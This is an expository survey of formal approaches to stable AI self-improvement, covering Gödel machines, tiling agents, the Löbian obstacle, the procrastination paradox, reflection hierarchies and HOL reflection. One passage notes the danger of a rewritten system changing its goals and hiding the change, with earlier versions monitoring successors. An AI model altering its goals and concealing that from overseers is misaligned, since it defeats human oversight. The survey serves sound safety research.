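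The proof searcher generates pairs of a program, called *switchprog*, and a proof. It searches for a proof of a target theorem, which states that running *switchprog* at a certain moment yields more utility than leaving the software as it is. If it finds one and that moment has not passed, the machine runs *switchprog*. *Switchprog* may rewrite almost anything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may even replace the utility function, provided that the change is an improvement according to the old one.

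The machine compares each rewrite with leaving its software as it is, which includes continuing the search and making any better rewrite that turns up later. So although the machine makes the first rewrite that passes, that rewrite must be better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, assuming that its axioms are consistent. The argument needs the axioms to be sound, because consistent axioms can still prove a false target theorem, which would lead to a bad rewrite.

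Schmidhuber also answers the worry that one good rewrite might lead to destructive ones. The machine makes the first rewrite only after proving that it is useful, taking into account all the later rewrites it leads to. If the new software will also rewrite itself whenever it finds a suitable proof, the first proof has to cover rewrites that nobody has found yet.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. He doesn't think this should worry us, since humans can't do much without a proof either. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the design as a reference point, and proves its own program of self-improvement equivalent to the Gödel machine in order to carry over the optimality guarantee.

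### Tiling agents

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a simpler rule, under which an agent acts only on a proof that the action achieves a goal G. They wanted agents that tile, as identical tiles cover a floor, meaning that each agent is willing to leave successors with its own design.

Suppose such an agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will have a proof that whatever action it takes achieves G. To approve the successor, the agent has to infer "the action achieves G" from "the successor has proved that its action achieves G".

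The agent can't check the successor's conclusion by going through the proof itself, because the proof doesn't exist yet and the Vingean principle rules out computing it in advance. It would instead need a general rule that whatever the successor proves is true. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent can prove this rule for its own proof system only in cases where it can already prove the conclusion without the rule.

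### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyze this obstacle for an agent that has a fallback, meaning a default action. They build on a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is part of its environment. In many formal models, an agent's future versions choose well by assumption. In this one, future versions are part of the environment too, and the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well.

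The agent makes one observation, o, and chooses one action, a. An action includes both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot arm, and which program it becomes afterwards, whether it rewrites its code or leaves it alone. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of each action after each observation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent only needs a definition of this function that it can use in proofs, and doesn't have to calculate any of the values.

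```
def A(o):
    a, proof = suggester(o)
    if proof is a valid proof in T of "EU(o, a) >= EU(o, fallback(o))":
        return a
    return fallback(o)
```

The suggester is an intelligent program that its designers don't fully trust. It proposes an action together with a proof in some theory T, such as ZFC set theory. The rest of the code is the verifier, which checks the proof. The statement in quotation marks is this agent's target theorem, that the action does at least as well as the fallback. The fallback might be to do nothing, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the suggester is meant to find something more useful.

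Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. The agent takes either the fallback or an action that T proves is at least as good, and if T is sound, that action really is at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use this same argument to approve a successor of the same design.

The agent compares its action with a fallback, as a meliorizer does, but it avoids the 5-and-10 problem because EU gives a value to every action, including those the agent doesn't take. A claim about the fallback therefore can't become vacuously true. The paper takes EU as given and doesn't address where correct logical counterfactuals come from.

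### How the approval is supposed to work

Suppose action a replaces the agent with a successor B that has the same design but its own suggester, fallback and theory T′. The derivation needs two conditions on the world and one on logic.

- **The value of the rewrite.** T proves that the value of action a is an average over what might happen next. With some probability, the successor makes an observation o′ and takes the action B(o′), which has the value EU′(o′, B(o′)). There is also some probability that the division between agent and environment breaks down, for instance because something interferes with the successor's internal workings. That case has a fixed value.
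- **The new fallback.** T proves that if the successor always used its fallback, this average would be at least the value of the old fallback.
- **Trust.** T proves that whatever T′ proves is true.

The agent can then prove the target theorem:

1. For every observation o′, either the successor takes its fallback or T′ proves that its action is at least as good as its fallback. This follows from the successor's code.
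2. By the trust condition, whatever T′ proves is true. So the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback in both cases.
3. The value of the rewrite is therefore at least what the new fallback would achieve on its own.
4. By the condition on the new fallback, that is at least the value of the old fallback.

For example, suppose the old fallback is worth 0.5. After the rewrite, there is a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown, worth 0.2, a 60 per cent chance of finding a clear road, where the new fallback is worth 0.7, and a 30 per cent chance of finding a blocked road, where it is worth 0.4. The new fallback alone is worth 0.02 + 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.56. The successor does at least as well as its fallback on either road, so the rewrite is worth at least 0.56. This is more than 0.5, so the agent can approve it.

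The proof does not refer to what the new suggester will propose, so the new suggester can be far more capable than the old one. This is the kind of abstract reasoning that the Vingean principle requires.

### Why the trust condition fails

An agent that improves its suggester would normally want to keep its axioms, so that T′ is the same theory as T. The trust condition then requires T to prove □X → X for every statement X. A theory with this axiom about itself can be written using quining, but it would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent.

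Trusting the successor about fewer statements does not solve the problem. Step 2 uses the trust condition only for statements of the form "action a′ is at least as good as the new fallback after observation o′". Suppose T trusts itself only about these statements. By Löb's theorem, T then proves all of them, for every observation and action, so it proves that the new fallback is the worst possible policy.

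This would make the verifier useless, because there would be a valid proof that any action the successor's suggester could propose, however destructive, is at least as good as the fallback.

If the agent and its successor both use ZFC, which mathematicians generally take to be consistent, the outcome is less serious, but the trust condition is false. The derivation stops at step 2, so the suggester cannot offer a proof of this kind. The agent keeps its fallback, even if the new program differs from the old one only in having a clearly better suggester.

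This also bears on Schmidhuber's remark that humans can't do much without a proof either. We can approve the rewrite because we believe ZFC is sound and can argue from that belief. The agent can follow every other step of our argument, but it can't prove that ZFC is sound.

### A safe successor that the agent rejects

The level-by-level method shows the failure in a small world. Let the agent choose between taking the five-dollar bill itself and building a successor. The successor can burn both bills, which is worth 0, or take the ten, and its fallback is to take the five. It has a provability oracle, and burning happens to be the first suggestion it considers:

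```
def B():
    if PA proves "0 >= 5":  return burn
    if PA proves "10 >= 5": return 10
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = build implies U() >= 5": return build
    return 5
```

PA is consistent, so it doesn't prove that 0 is at least 5, and the successor would take the ten. But PA can't prove that the successor won't burn the bills:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
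| What the successor would do | burn the bills | take the ten |
| What building would yield | 0 | 10 |
| Does the agent's test succeed? | yes | no |
| What the agent does | builds | takes the five |
| Utility | 0 | 5 |

At level 0 the agent builds the successor, which burns the bills. This makes the statement "A() = build implies U() ≥ 5" false at level 0, so the agent's test fails at every higher level. The agent actually takes the five, although building would have yielded 10.

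Moving both programs to PA+1 doesn't help, because the successor then burns the bills at levels 0 and 1. The agent now ignores level 0 but still has to allow for level 1.

If the successor checked one written proof instead of consulting an oracle, the agent could run the check in advance and see that it fails. PA can prove that a particular string of symbols is not a valid proof, but it can't prove that *no* valid proof supports burning the bills. The agent needs this general claim when it can't predict the successor's suggestions.

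### What this means for the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. The obstacle therefore affects how it evaluates both the suggested action and the fallback.

If the new program is a Gödel machine with the same axioms as the old one, the old machine can't prove that those axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that its successor will prove something false and act on it. The old machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider that undesirable.

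The machine must also prove that carrying on with its current software is worse. It can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it could verify any policy, including the best one if its suggester happened to propose it. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite does strictly better than carrying on. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the rewrite be no worse. By the same reasoning, this helps only if the machine can prove that the rewrite is at least as good as any policy the old software might have adopted by chance.

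Some rewrites avoid the problem. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward, and the machine has to prove that it should abandon a long preparatory phase and start pressing. Each step without a press loses reward that no later rewrite can recover, so the proof doesn't depend on what the machine might prove later. He also suggests that the value of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines may be easy to prove. That case is less clear, because finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good.

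*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader limit on automatic approval. It considers a gate, a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. In the simplest case, a program counts as good if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and an update is an improvement if it replaces a bad program with a good one. No gate accepts every improvement and rejects every other update. For any gate, there is a candidate program that runs the gate on the update that would install the candidate, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the old program is bad, the gate is wrong about this update either way.

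An agent that accepts an update only if a sound system proves it is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does, never accepts a bad update. Moser and colleagues show that such an agent must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list every provable improvement by going through all proofs in order. If the agent missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to this list would give a complete list of improvements. No program can produce a complete list, because that would involve recognising every old program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever.

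That result holds even when the gate has much stronger axioms than the programs it judges, but it doesn't show that anyone would want the improvements the gate misses. The candidate in the first proof is constructed only to contradict the gate. The Löbian obstacle, by contrast, blocks an update that a designer would propose, one that improves the suggester and keeps the same verifier and axioms.

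### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent the missing premise is dangerous, even though the premise seems harmless. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed even if that version waits too. The agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that waiting does no harm. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

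The story fits the suggester-verifier design. Pressing is the fallback, worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next version's action is worth. The target theorem is that waiting is worth at least 1.

1. If the next version presses, waiting is worth 1.
2. If the next version waits, its verifier has accepted a proof that waiting is worth at least 1.
3. By the trust condition, that proof's conclusion is true.
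4. So waiting is worth at least 1 in both cases, and the agent waits.

The agent's mistaken belief that waiting is worth 1 is consistent with its description of the world. If every version waits, the rule for the value of waiting reduces to "waiting is worth what waiting is worth", which is true whether the value is 1 or 0.

The argument relies on little about formal proof except trust in the next version's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of it also cause problems for two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which uses probabilities instead of proofs. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives another version without proofs. It uses an idealised oracle that reports how likely programs are to give certain outputs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button unless the oracle gives probability 1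 that some later agent will.

Suppose the probability that a given agent or a later one presses were below 1. The probability for the later agents alone would then also be below 1, so the given agent would have to press, which would make the probability 1 and contradict the assumption. The oracle must therefore report at every step that someone will press, and it can do so consistently even if nobody ever presses. The post traces the error to an endless chain of agents, each considering the next one's reasoning sound.

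A commenter argued that the reasoning is invalid because it is an induction without a starting point. If there is a last agent, it has nobody to leave the button to, so it presses. Another doubted that endless postponement could happen in real life and asked whether the problem came from the infinite setting rather than from agents trusting their successors. One reply was that even in an infinite setting, a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal system that does not yield this conclusion does not capture how people reason, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

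Another possible solution is to make waiting reduce the value the agent gets. If each step of waiting loses a tenth of the value, waiting is worth at most 0.9, and a consistent agent that knows this can't prove that it is worth 1. According to the discussion, agents would probably act optimally if events mattered less and less the further they were in the future. But the discussion also raised the question of whether we want such values, since they would imply that a wonderful civilisation that lasts for some finite time and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

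The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* explains that an agent needs some trust in its successors, but the strongest ways of providing that trust lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

An agent that uses ordinary ZFC lacks the trust condition, so step 3 fails. With no proof in favour of waiting, the agent takes its fallback and presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The step that fails here is the same one the agent needs to approve a better suggester, so a repair has to allow the step in that case without also letting the agent leave the button to its successors forever.

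## Logical methods for trusting a successor

An agent can't prove that its own axioms are sound, but it can prove this about some weaker ones. Fallenstein and Soares therefore begin with a fix in which every successor uses a weaker system than its builder. Let T0 be ZFC. T1 adds to T0 the axiom "if T0 proves X, then X" for each statement X. T2 extends T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because approval requires assuming that whatever T6 proves is true, and the new axioms of T7 provide that assumption.

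The repair works in the small world where the successor might burn both bills. Suppose the successor still searches in PA, but the agent now searches in PA+1:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| What the successor would do | burn the bills | take the ten |
| Does the agent's test succeed? | yes | yes |
| What the agent does | builds | builds |
| Utility | 0 | 10 |

PA+1 ignores level 0, the only level at which the successor burns the bills, so the agent builds the successor and gets 10.

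However, each rewrite uses up one level of trust. An agent that starts with T7 can rewrite itself seven times, and the last successor, which uses T0, can't approve another rewrite by this argument. Turing and Feferman studied similar sequences that continue past the finite numbers into the infinite ordinals. An agent that starts at the first infinite level can move to Tn for any finite n, so it can choose how many rewrites will follow. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so these agents can also approve only finitely many rewrites by this argument.

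### An infinite sequence of sound systems

At MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence that never runs out. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives each system C(n) the axioms of PA and one more:

*If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then C(n+1) is consistent.*

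For any particular n, PA can check that n doesn't encode such a proof, so C(n) proves that C(n+1) is consistent. The condition seems pointless, since it always holds if ZFC is consistent. But PA can't prove that it always holds, and this keeps the sequence from collapsing:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of C(n) then has a false premise and adds nothing, so C(n) is equivalent to PA.
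2. C(n−1) adds the consistency of PA, which makes it PA+1. Continuing down to C(0) gives PA+n. ZFC proves that all these systems are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then C(0) is consistent". Turned round, this is "if C(0) is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
4. If C(0) really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

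C(0) is therefore consistent if ZFC is. The later systems are consistent too, because if C(n+1) were inconsistent, C(n) could prove it. C(n) also proves that C(n+1) is consistent, so C(n) would itself be inconsistent. All the extra axioms are then true, so the systems are sound.

The trust covers only statements of the form "for every time t, a checkable property holds", such as "the world is not destroyed before time t". Suppose C(n+1) proves a false statement of this kind. Then the property fails at some time, and C(n+1) also proves that it fails then, so C(n+1) is inconsistent. C(n) proves each step of this argument and also proves that C(n+1) is consistent, so it proves that any statement of this kind provable in C(n+1) is true. "Someone will press the button at some time" doesn't have this form, because no finite amount of waiting can refute it. The sequence therefore gives the agent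 no new reason to leave the button to its successors.

The systems get weaker along the sequence, but not by much. Logicians measure a system's strength by an ordinal, and since ordinals can't decrease forever, the systems' ordinals must eventually stop falling. Fallenstein conjectured that they equal PA's ordinal from the start.

### Putting utility into the right form

An agent usually wants more than to avoid a disaster. Fallenstein and Soares show that it can also compare total utilities if later steps count for less. Give each future step t a weight, with weights that add up to a finite total, and a utility between 0 and 1. The agent wants to prove that the weighted total for its action is at least the weighted total for its fallback. Both totals are infinite sums, so the claim isn't directly checkable. It is equivalent to the following claim about all times T and T′:

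*The action's total up to T, plus the sum of all the weights after T, is at least the fallback's total up to T′.*

The left side is calculated as if the action gets the highest possible utility after T, and the right side as if the fallback gets nothing after T′. As T and T′ grow, the two sides approach the true totals. If the weights, their sum and the utilities are computable fractions, a program can check the claim for any given T and T′.

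For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and suppose the action yields 0.6 at every step while the fallback yields 0.8. After three steps, the action's weighted total is 0.525. The remaining weights add up to 0.125, so its final total can't exceed 0.65. The fallback's total is already 0.7. If a successor had proved that the action was at least as good as the fallback, the arithmetic for these three steps would refute its conclusion.

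The restriction rules out any goal that can't be expressed this way, including goals that give the distant future as much weight as the present.

### The limits of such sequences

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) summarizes what mathematicians know about sequences of systems that each prove the next one consistent. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that a program can generate an infinite sequence of this kind in which every system is sound. However, if PA proves that every system in a program-generated sequence proves the next one consistent, then the systems are inconsistent. An agent in Fallenstein's sequence can therefore approve its next rewrite, but it can't use PA to prove that all its descendants will be able to approve theirs.

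A slightly stronger kind of trust is possible. There is a sequence in which each system correctly trusts the next about statements of the form "for every x there is a y with a checkable property". The next more complex statements have the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, a checkable property holds". Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of systems that are all reliable about these statements and that each prove the next one reliable. Łełyk and Walsh construct such sequences by dropping the requirement that a program can list them, but an agent needs to know which system to give its successor.

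### The waterfall

Marcello Herreshoff's "waterfall" goes beyond this limit by giving up soundness. It is an infinite sequence W(0), W(1), W(2) and so on, in which each system trusts the next about every statement. The definition looks circular because each system's axioms mention the theorems of the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports that Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

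Łełyk and Walsh reproduce a closely related construction by Albert Visser. The nth system trusts the next completely unless some number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a set theory slightly weaker than ZFC. If one does, the system falls back to a weak base system. This is the same kind of condition as in Fallenstein's sequence, and it keeps the systems consistent. But Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem implies that systems with this much trust in each other can't all be sound, and Fallenstein confirms this for the waterfall.

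This exposes the waterfall to the procrastination paradox. Every agent in the line proves "someone will press the button" and leaves the pressing to the next agent, so no one ever presses it and the theorem is false. Consistency doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that no agent also proves the opposite. The waterfall lets an agent approve a better suggester, but a proof from such a system no longer shows that the agent will get what it wants.

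### Reasoning with an unknown number of steps

The agent and its successor can use exactly the same system if the trust depends on an unspecified number. Fallenstein's method for doing this is called parametric polymorphism. The system has a symbol κ that stands for some natural number, and no axiom determines which. It also has the following axiom for each statement:

*If κ is greater than 0 and this system proves the statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.*

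If the statement is a contradiction, the axiom amounts to "if κ is greater than 0, this system is consistent". The system can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it doesn't prove its own consistency, and the axiom doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose the agent's goal is to keep the world safe for κ steps, and it considers building a successor with the same system and the same goal:

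1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor acts only on a proof that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps.
3. By the axiom, the successor's action really keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. The agent can check the current step itself, which brings the total to κ.

The successor can use the same argument, so the design can continue indefinitely. We can see from outside that the argument works for every value of κ, so the world stays safe for any number of steps. The agent can't draw this conclusion. It can't prove that a successor won't turn out to be inconsistent after step κ, but it builds the successor anyway because its goal doesn't cover later steps.

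The method works only for goals that can be divided into separate steps. One later variant removed κ from the goal, but then an agent could again leave the button to its successors forever. This problem disappears if every failure to reach the goal is certain after finitely many steps, a condition similar to the restriction in Fallenstein's infinite sequence. Another variant let κ stand for infinite ordinals, but its proof failed because some infinite ordinals have no predecessor, so κ − 1 is undefined for them.

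### A test problem with chocolate

A small puzzle isolates the decision about a successor from everything else. Someone asks a program X one of two questions. The first is whether it would like some chocolate. The second shows it the code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its replacement. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those programs accept does too, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. X has a provability oracle for PA and always says yes to chocolate itself, so only its rule for accepting replacements matters:

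| X accepts Y if | Does X accept itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| never | no | X wins but can't improve |
| Y has the same code as X | yes | X wins but rejects any change, however small |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | no | X wins but rejects its own design |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, so is Y" | yes | X accepts every loser |
| PA proves that Y can't fail sooner than X | yes | X wins and accepts many changed versions of itself |

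The third rule runs into the Löbian obstacle, because PA can't prove that every program it proves to be a winner really is one.

The fourth rule adds the assumption that X is a winner to avoid the obstacle, but it fails because of Löb's theorem. Let Y be a loser. If PA proves "if X is a winner, so is Y", then X accepts Y and becomes a loser, which makes the statement vacuously true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement, and X accepts Y.

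The last rule counts replacements. A program fails at step 1 if it refuses chocolate, at step 2 if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. If X accepted a program that fails at step 5, X would fail at step 6. This doesn't make "Y can't fail sooner than X" true, so the bad argument no longer works. If PA is sound, X is also a winner. X can't fail at step 1, so no program it accepts can fail at step 1. X therefore can't fail at step 2, so no program it accepts can fail at step 2, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

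Löb's theorem can also help a program trust its successor. Let X′ be a rewritten version of X that applies the same rule to itself, and let E be the statement that X and X′ fail at the same step or never fail. If PA proves E, then it proves that Y can't fail sooner than X exactly when it proves that Y can't fail sooner than X′. The two programs then accept the same replacements, which makes E true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves E, and X accepts X′.

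X only has to prove that replacing itself won't make failure happen sooner, not that its successor is safe. But the puzzle leaves out utilities and uncertainty, and the only kind of failure it includes happens at a definite step.

### Reflection in a working theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented some of these ideas in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar and collaborators had already formalised inside HOL what it means for something to be provable in HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar added a tool that produces theorems of the form "if this statement is provable in HOL, then it is true".

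The method uses two separate copies of the logic. The outer copy contains a description of the inner one and a model of it, which is a collection of objects about which the inner copy's theorems are true. For each statement, the tool proves that the statement means the same in the model as outside it. So if the inner copy proves the statement, the statement is true in the model and therefore also outside it.

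To build the model, the outer copy must assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual ways of forming bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. The inner copy can't make the same assumption. The outer copy needs n + 1 nested cardinals of this kind to trust proofs that assume n, so the number of cardinals forms another descending sequence.

Fallenstein and Kumar then adapt parametric polymorphism to remove the fixed limit. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If the part that approves replacements never changes, the system needs only one theorem about the reliability of proofs. If an update may change that part too, each version must trust the proofs that later versions will accept.

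A system is "safe for t updates" if it and all the versions it permits over t updates are safe. A new version must come with a proof that, for every t, it is safe for t updates if there are t nested cardinals. When the old version relies on this proof, it needs one more cardinal, but it has also used up one update, so the two changes cancel and the same rule can apply again. Someone still has to assume from outside the system that there are enough cardinals for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists commonly study, guarantees this.

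In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert judged this to be the first system to support arbitrarily deep towers of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic. The expert also pointed out that nobody had yet used it to verify a self-updating program, and that HOL still seemed to lack the proof checker such a program would have to run. Kumar led a follow-up project, but Soares (2016) reported in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that it was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

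Milawa, an earlier theorem prover, can replace its entire proof checker if given a proof that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one accepts. A new checker can therefore find proofs faster but can't prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to build a version that would accept any new checker proved sound, even one that could prove more theorems.

### Beliefs that escape Löb's theorem

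One could also change the rules of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this idea to the logics philosophers and game theorists use for belief and knowledge, where the box means "the agent believes" or "the agent knows" instead of "PA proves".

The standard logic of belief includes the three rules for boxes that Löb's theorem needs, and it also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. These rules conflict if the agent can form self-referential sentences. The agent believes that its beliefs are consistent, so it ends up believing a contradiction, just as PA would prove one if it proved its own consistency.

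Ahrenbach drops the third rule, under which an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. He also drops the rule that an agent that doesn't believe something believes that it doesn't, because this would imply the third rule. He replaces them with two weaker conditions. Under the first, an agent that believes something can't also believe that it doesn't know it. Under the second, an agent that believes something can't know that it doesn't know it. These agents have consistent beliefs, but they can be wrong or uncertain about what they believe.

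A proof-searching agent can't drop the third rule without losing the ability to verify proofs. Under Ahrenbach's rules for knowledge, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. These rules also lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "the agent doesn't know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. This proves that the agent doesn't know the sentence, which is what the sentence asserts. The sentence is therefore a theorem, so the agent does know it. This contradiction doesn't depend on the third rule, so dropping that rule protects the agent's beliefs but not its knowledge.

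### Does the obstacle matter?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, doubted that a real AI system would ever run into the Löbian obstacle. In an exchange with Fallenstein, he described a program that replaces its routine for choosing actions. Checking an arbitrary new routine may be impossible, but the program chooses the routine, so it can pick one that is easy to check. For example, it could divide the states of the world into finitely many groups and reason about which groups can lead to which others. Engineers use such techniques to verify complex software. More generally, the program could require a proof that each change is safe.

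Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work started from the demand for a proof, and that the difficulty was not that some changes are too complicated to check. The first system in a long line has to justify a process whose millionth product will use design principles that neither the programmers nor the first system understand. It has to argue that this product is safe because its predecessor builds only safe systems. Fallenstein thought Steinhardt himself used this argument when he assumed that a proof of safety makes a change safe, while calling it naive for the AI to do the same.

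Steinhardt still wanted a concrete example, and said the ones he could think of from his own work suggested the opposite. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could yet write down a real self-rewriting AI. They agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle. But Fallenstein didn't think ordinary reasoning could give the very high confidence needed over many rewrites, and knew of no way to get it except formal proof.

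Christiano's Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* questions how much confidence in a successor is necessary. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, by which time the original design work is obsolete. Christiano therefore thinks the relevant number of rewrites is in the tens, not the billions. Earlier versions can also monitor their successors. The dangerous errors are those that change a system's goals and lead it to hide the change, and he expects these to be much easier to avoid than errors in general. If a very reliable rewrite is still hard to achieve, an AI with human-level judgement could work on that problem.

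If he is right about the number, the simplest repair might be enough, since an agent that starts with T100 can rewrite itself a hundred times. An adviser who reviewed the HOL paper for Open Philanthropy made a similar suggestion, and also proposed that an agent could improve one component at a time, as long as each component kept some fairly weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He agreed that finite amounts of trust help "in a sense", but said he wasn't planning to run agents that reason in arithmetic. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of our incomplete understanding of how a system can reason well about itself, and thought that treating the symptom would not improve that understanding.

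Both of the foundation's advisers doubted that practical AI systems would reason mainly by proving theorems. One expected systems to use logic only when it is useful. The other expected developers to train systems to reason well and then test their reliability, which is how the leading systems have been built since. Christiano argues that people trust themselves because of their track record, not because of an axiom, and that an AI could treat its own past judgements like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that new information can overturn.

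Soares answered that heuristics that approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either, and that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. But he agreed that a principled method of reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid the problem, and said that MIRI was trying to find one. He thought he and the advisers mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He also thought basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI comes first more easily than they believed.

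## Choosing by probability or testing instead of proof

An agent that finds no usable proof can instead assign a probability to each statement it can't prove and take the action with the highest expected utility. In the bet on the undecidable sentence G, it would need no default action because it would bet on whichever side it thought more likely. In 2012, Fallenstein proposed a way to assign these probabilities, which Dai had left to the "mathematical intuition subroutine".

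### Worlds that may be impossible

Ordinary probability theory is little use for mathematical uncertainty, because it gives every theorem probability 1. Someone who doesn't know the millionth digit of pi has to consider ten digits, although nine of them contradict arithmetic. Fallenstein therefore defined probabilities over "logical worlds", some of which are impossible:

1. Collect every sentence of arithmetic shorter than 3^^^3 symbols, the enormous number from Dai's example.
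2. List every way of marking these sentences true or false. Each way is a world.
3. Go through the first 4^^^^4 theorems of PA, a far larger number still, and discard every world that one of these theorems refutes.
4. Give all the remaining worlds the same probability.

The probability of a sentence is the share of remaining worlds in which it is true. Many of these worlds contain contradictions that only theorems later in the list would reveal. The calculation is finite, so a short program could do it, though no real computer could finish it.

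In a miniature version with the two bills, the four sentences "A() = 5", "A() = 10", "U() = 5" and "U() = 10" give 16 worlds. PA easily proves that the agent takes exactly one bill and that the utility is the value of that bill. That leaves one world where the agent takes the five and gets 5, and one where it takes the ten and gets 10. Only one of them is possible, but the agent doesn't yet know which, so it can compare them.

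The agent chooses a policy, which is a table that gives an action for every observation it might make:

```
def A(observation):
    for each policy m:
        if P("A follows m") == 0: return m(observation)
    for each policy m:
        EU(m) = sum over u of  u * P("U() = u", given "A follows m")
    return the action that the policy with the highest EU gives for observation
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, with probability 0 in place of a proof that the agent won't act. It also keeps the second loop from dividing by zero. The agent never acts in the first loop, because sound axioms can't refute the true world, so it is always among the remaining worlds. If the agent followed a policy m because "A follows m" had probability 0, that statement would be true in the true world, and its probability would have been above 0.

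Fallenstein gave the worlds equal weight "for lack of a better idea" and knew little about the resulting probabilities. They converge as the list of theorems grows, provided the limit on sentence length stays fixed. Fallenstein didn't know whether they also converge as that limit rises, and suspected that an odd enough way of writing sentences as strings could distort them. The agent no longer needs a default in the bet on G, but it backs the side with more worlds, and nobody has shown that this count has much to do with how plausible G is. One reader thought the proposal obscured the hard part, reconciling the probabilities that short proofs support with the certainties that long proofs bring. Fallenstein replied that the proposal was only meant to define what maximising expected utility over logical possibilities could mean.

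*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that no computable probability distribution can respect all the consequences of first-order logic. Any computable distribution must therefore put some weight on impossible worlds, and in fact it gives the fully consistent worlds a combined probability of 0.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent judging a successor of its own design must assign probabilities to statements about probabilities like its own. Tarski's theorem of 1936 suggested that this would fail. It shows that no expressive language can define which of its own sentences are true, because the language could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that such a language can still contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner gives to the language's sentences.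 MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this a "loophole".

These probabilities satisfy a reflection principle. If a < P(X) < b, the reasoner gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(X) < b". It therefore knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

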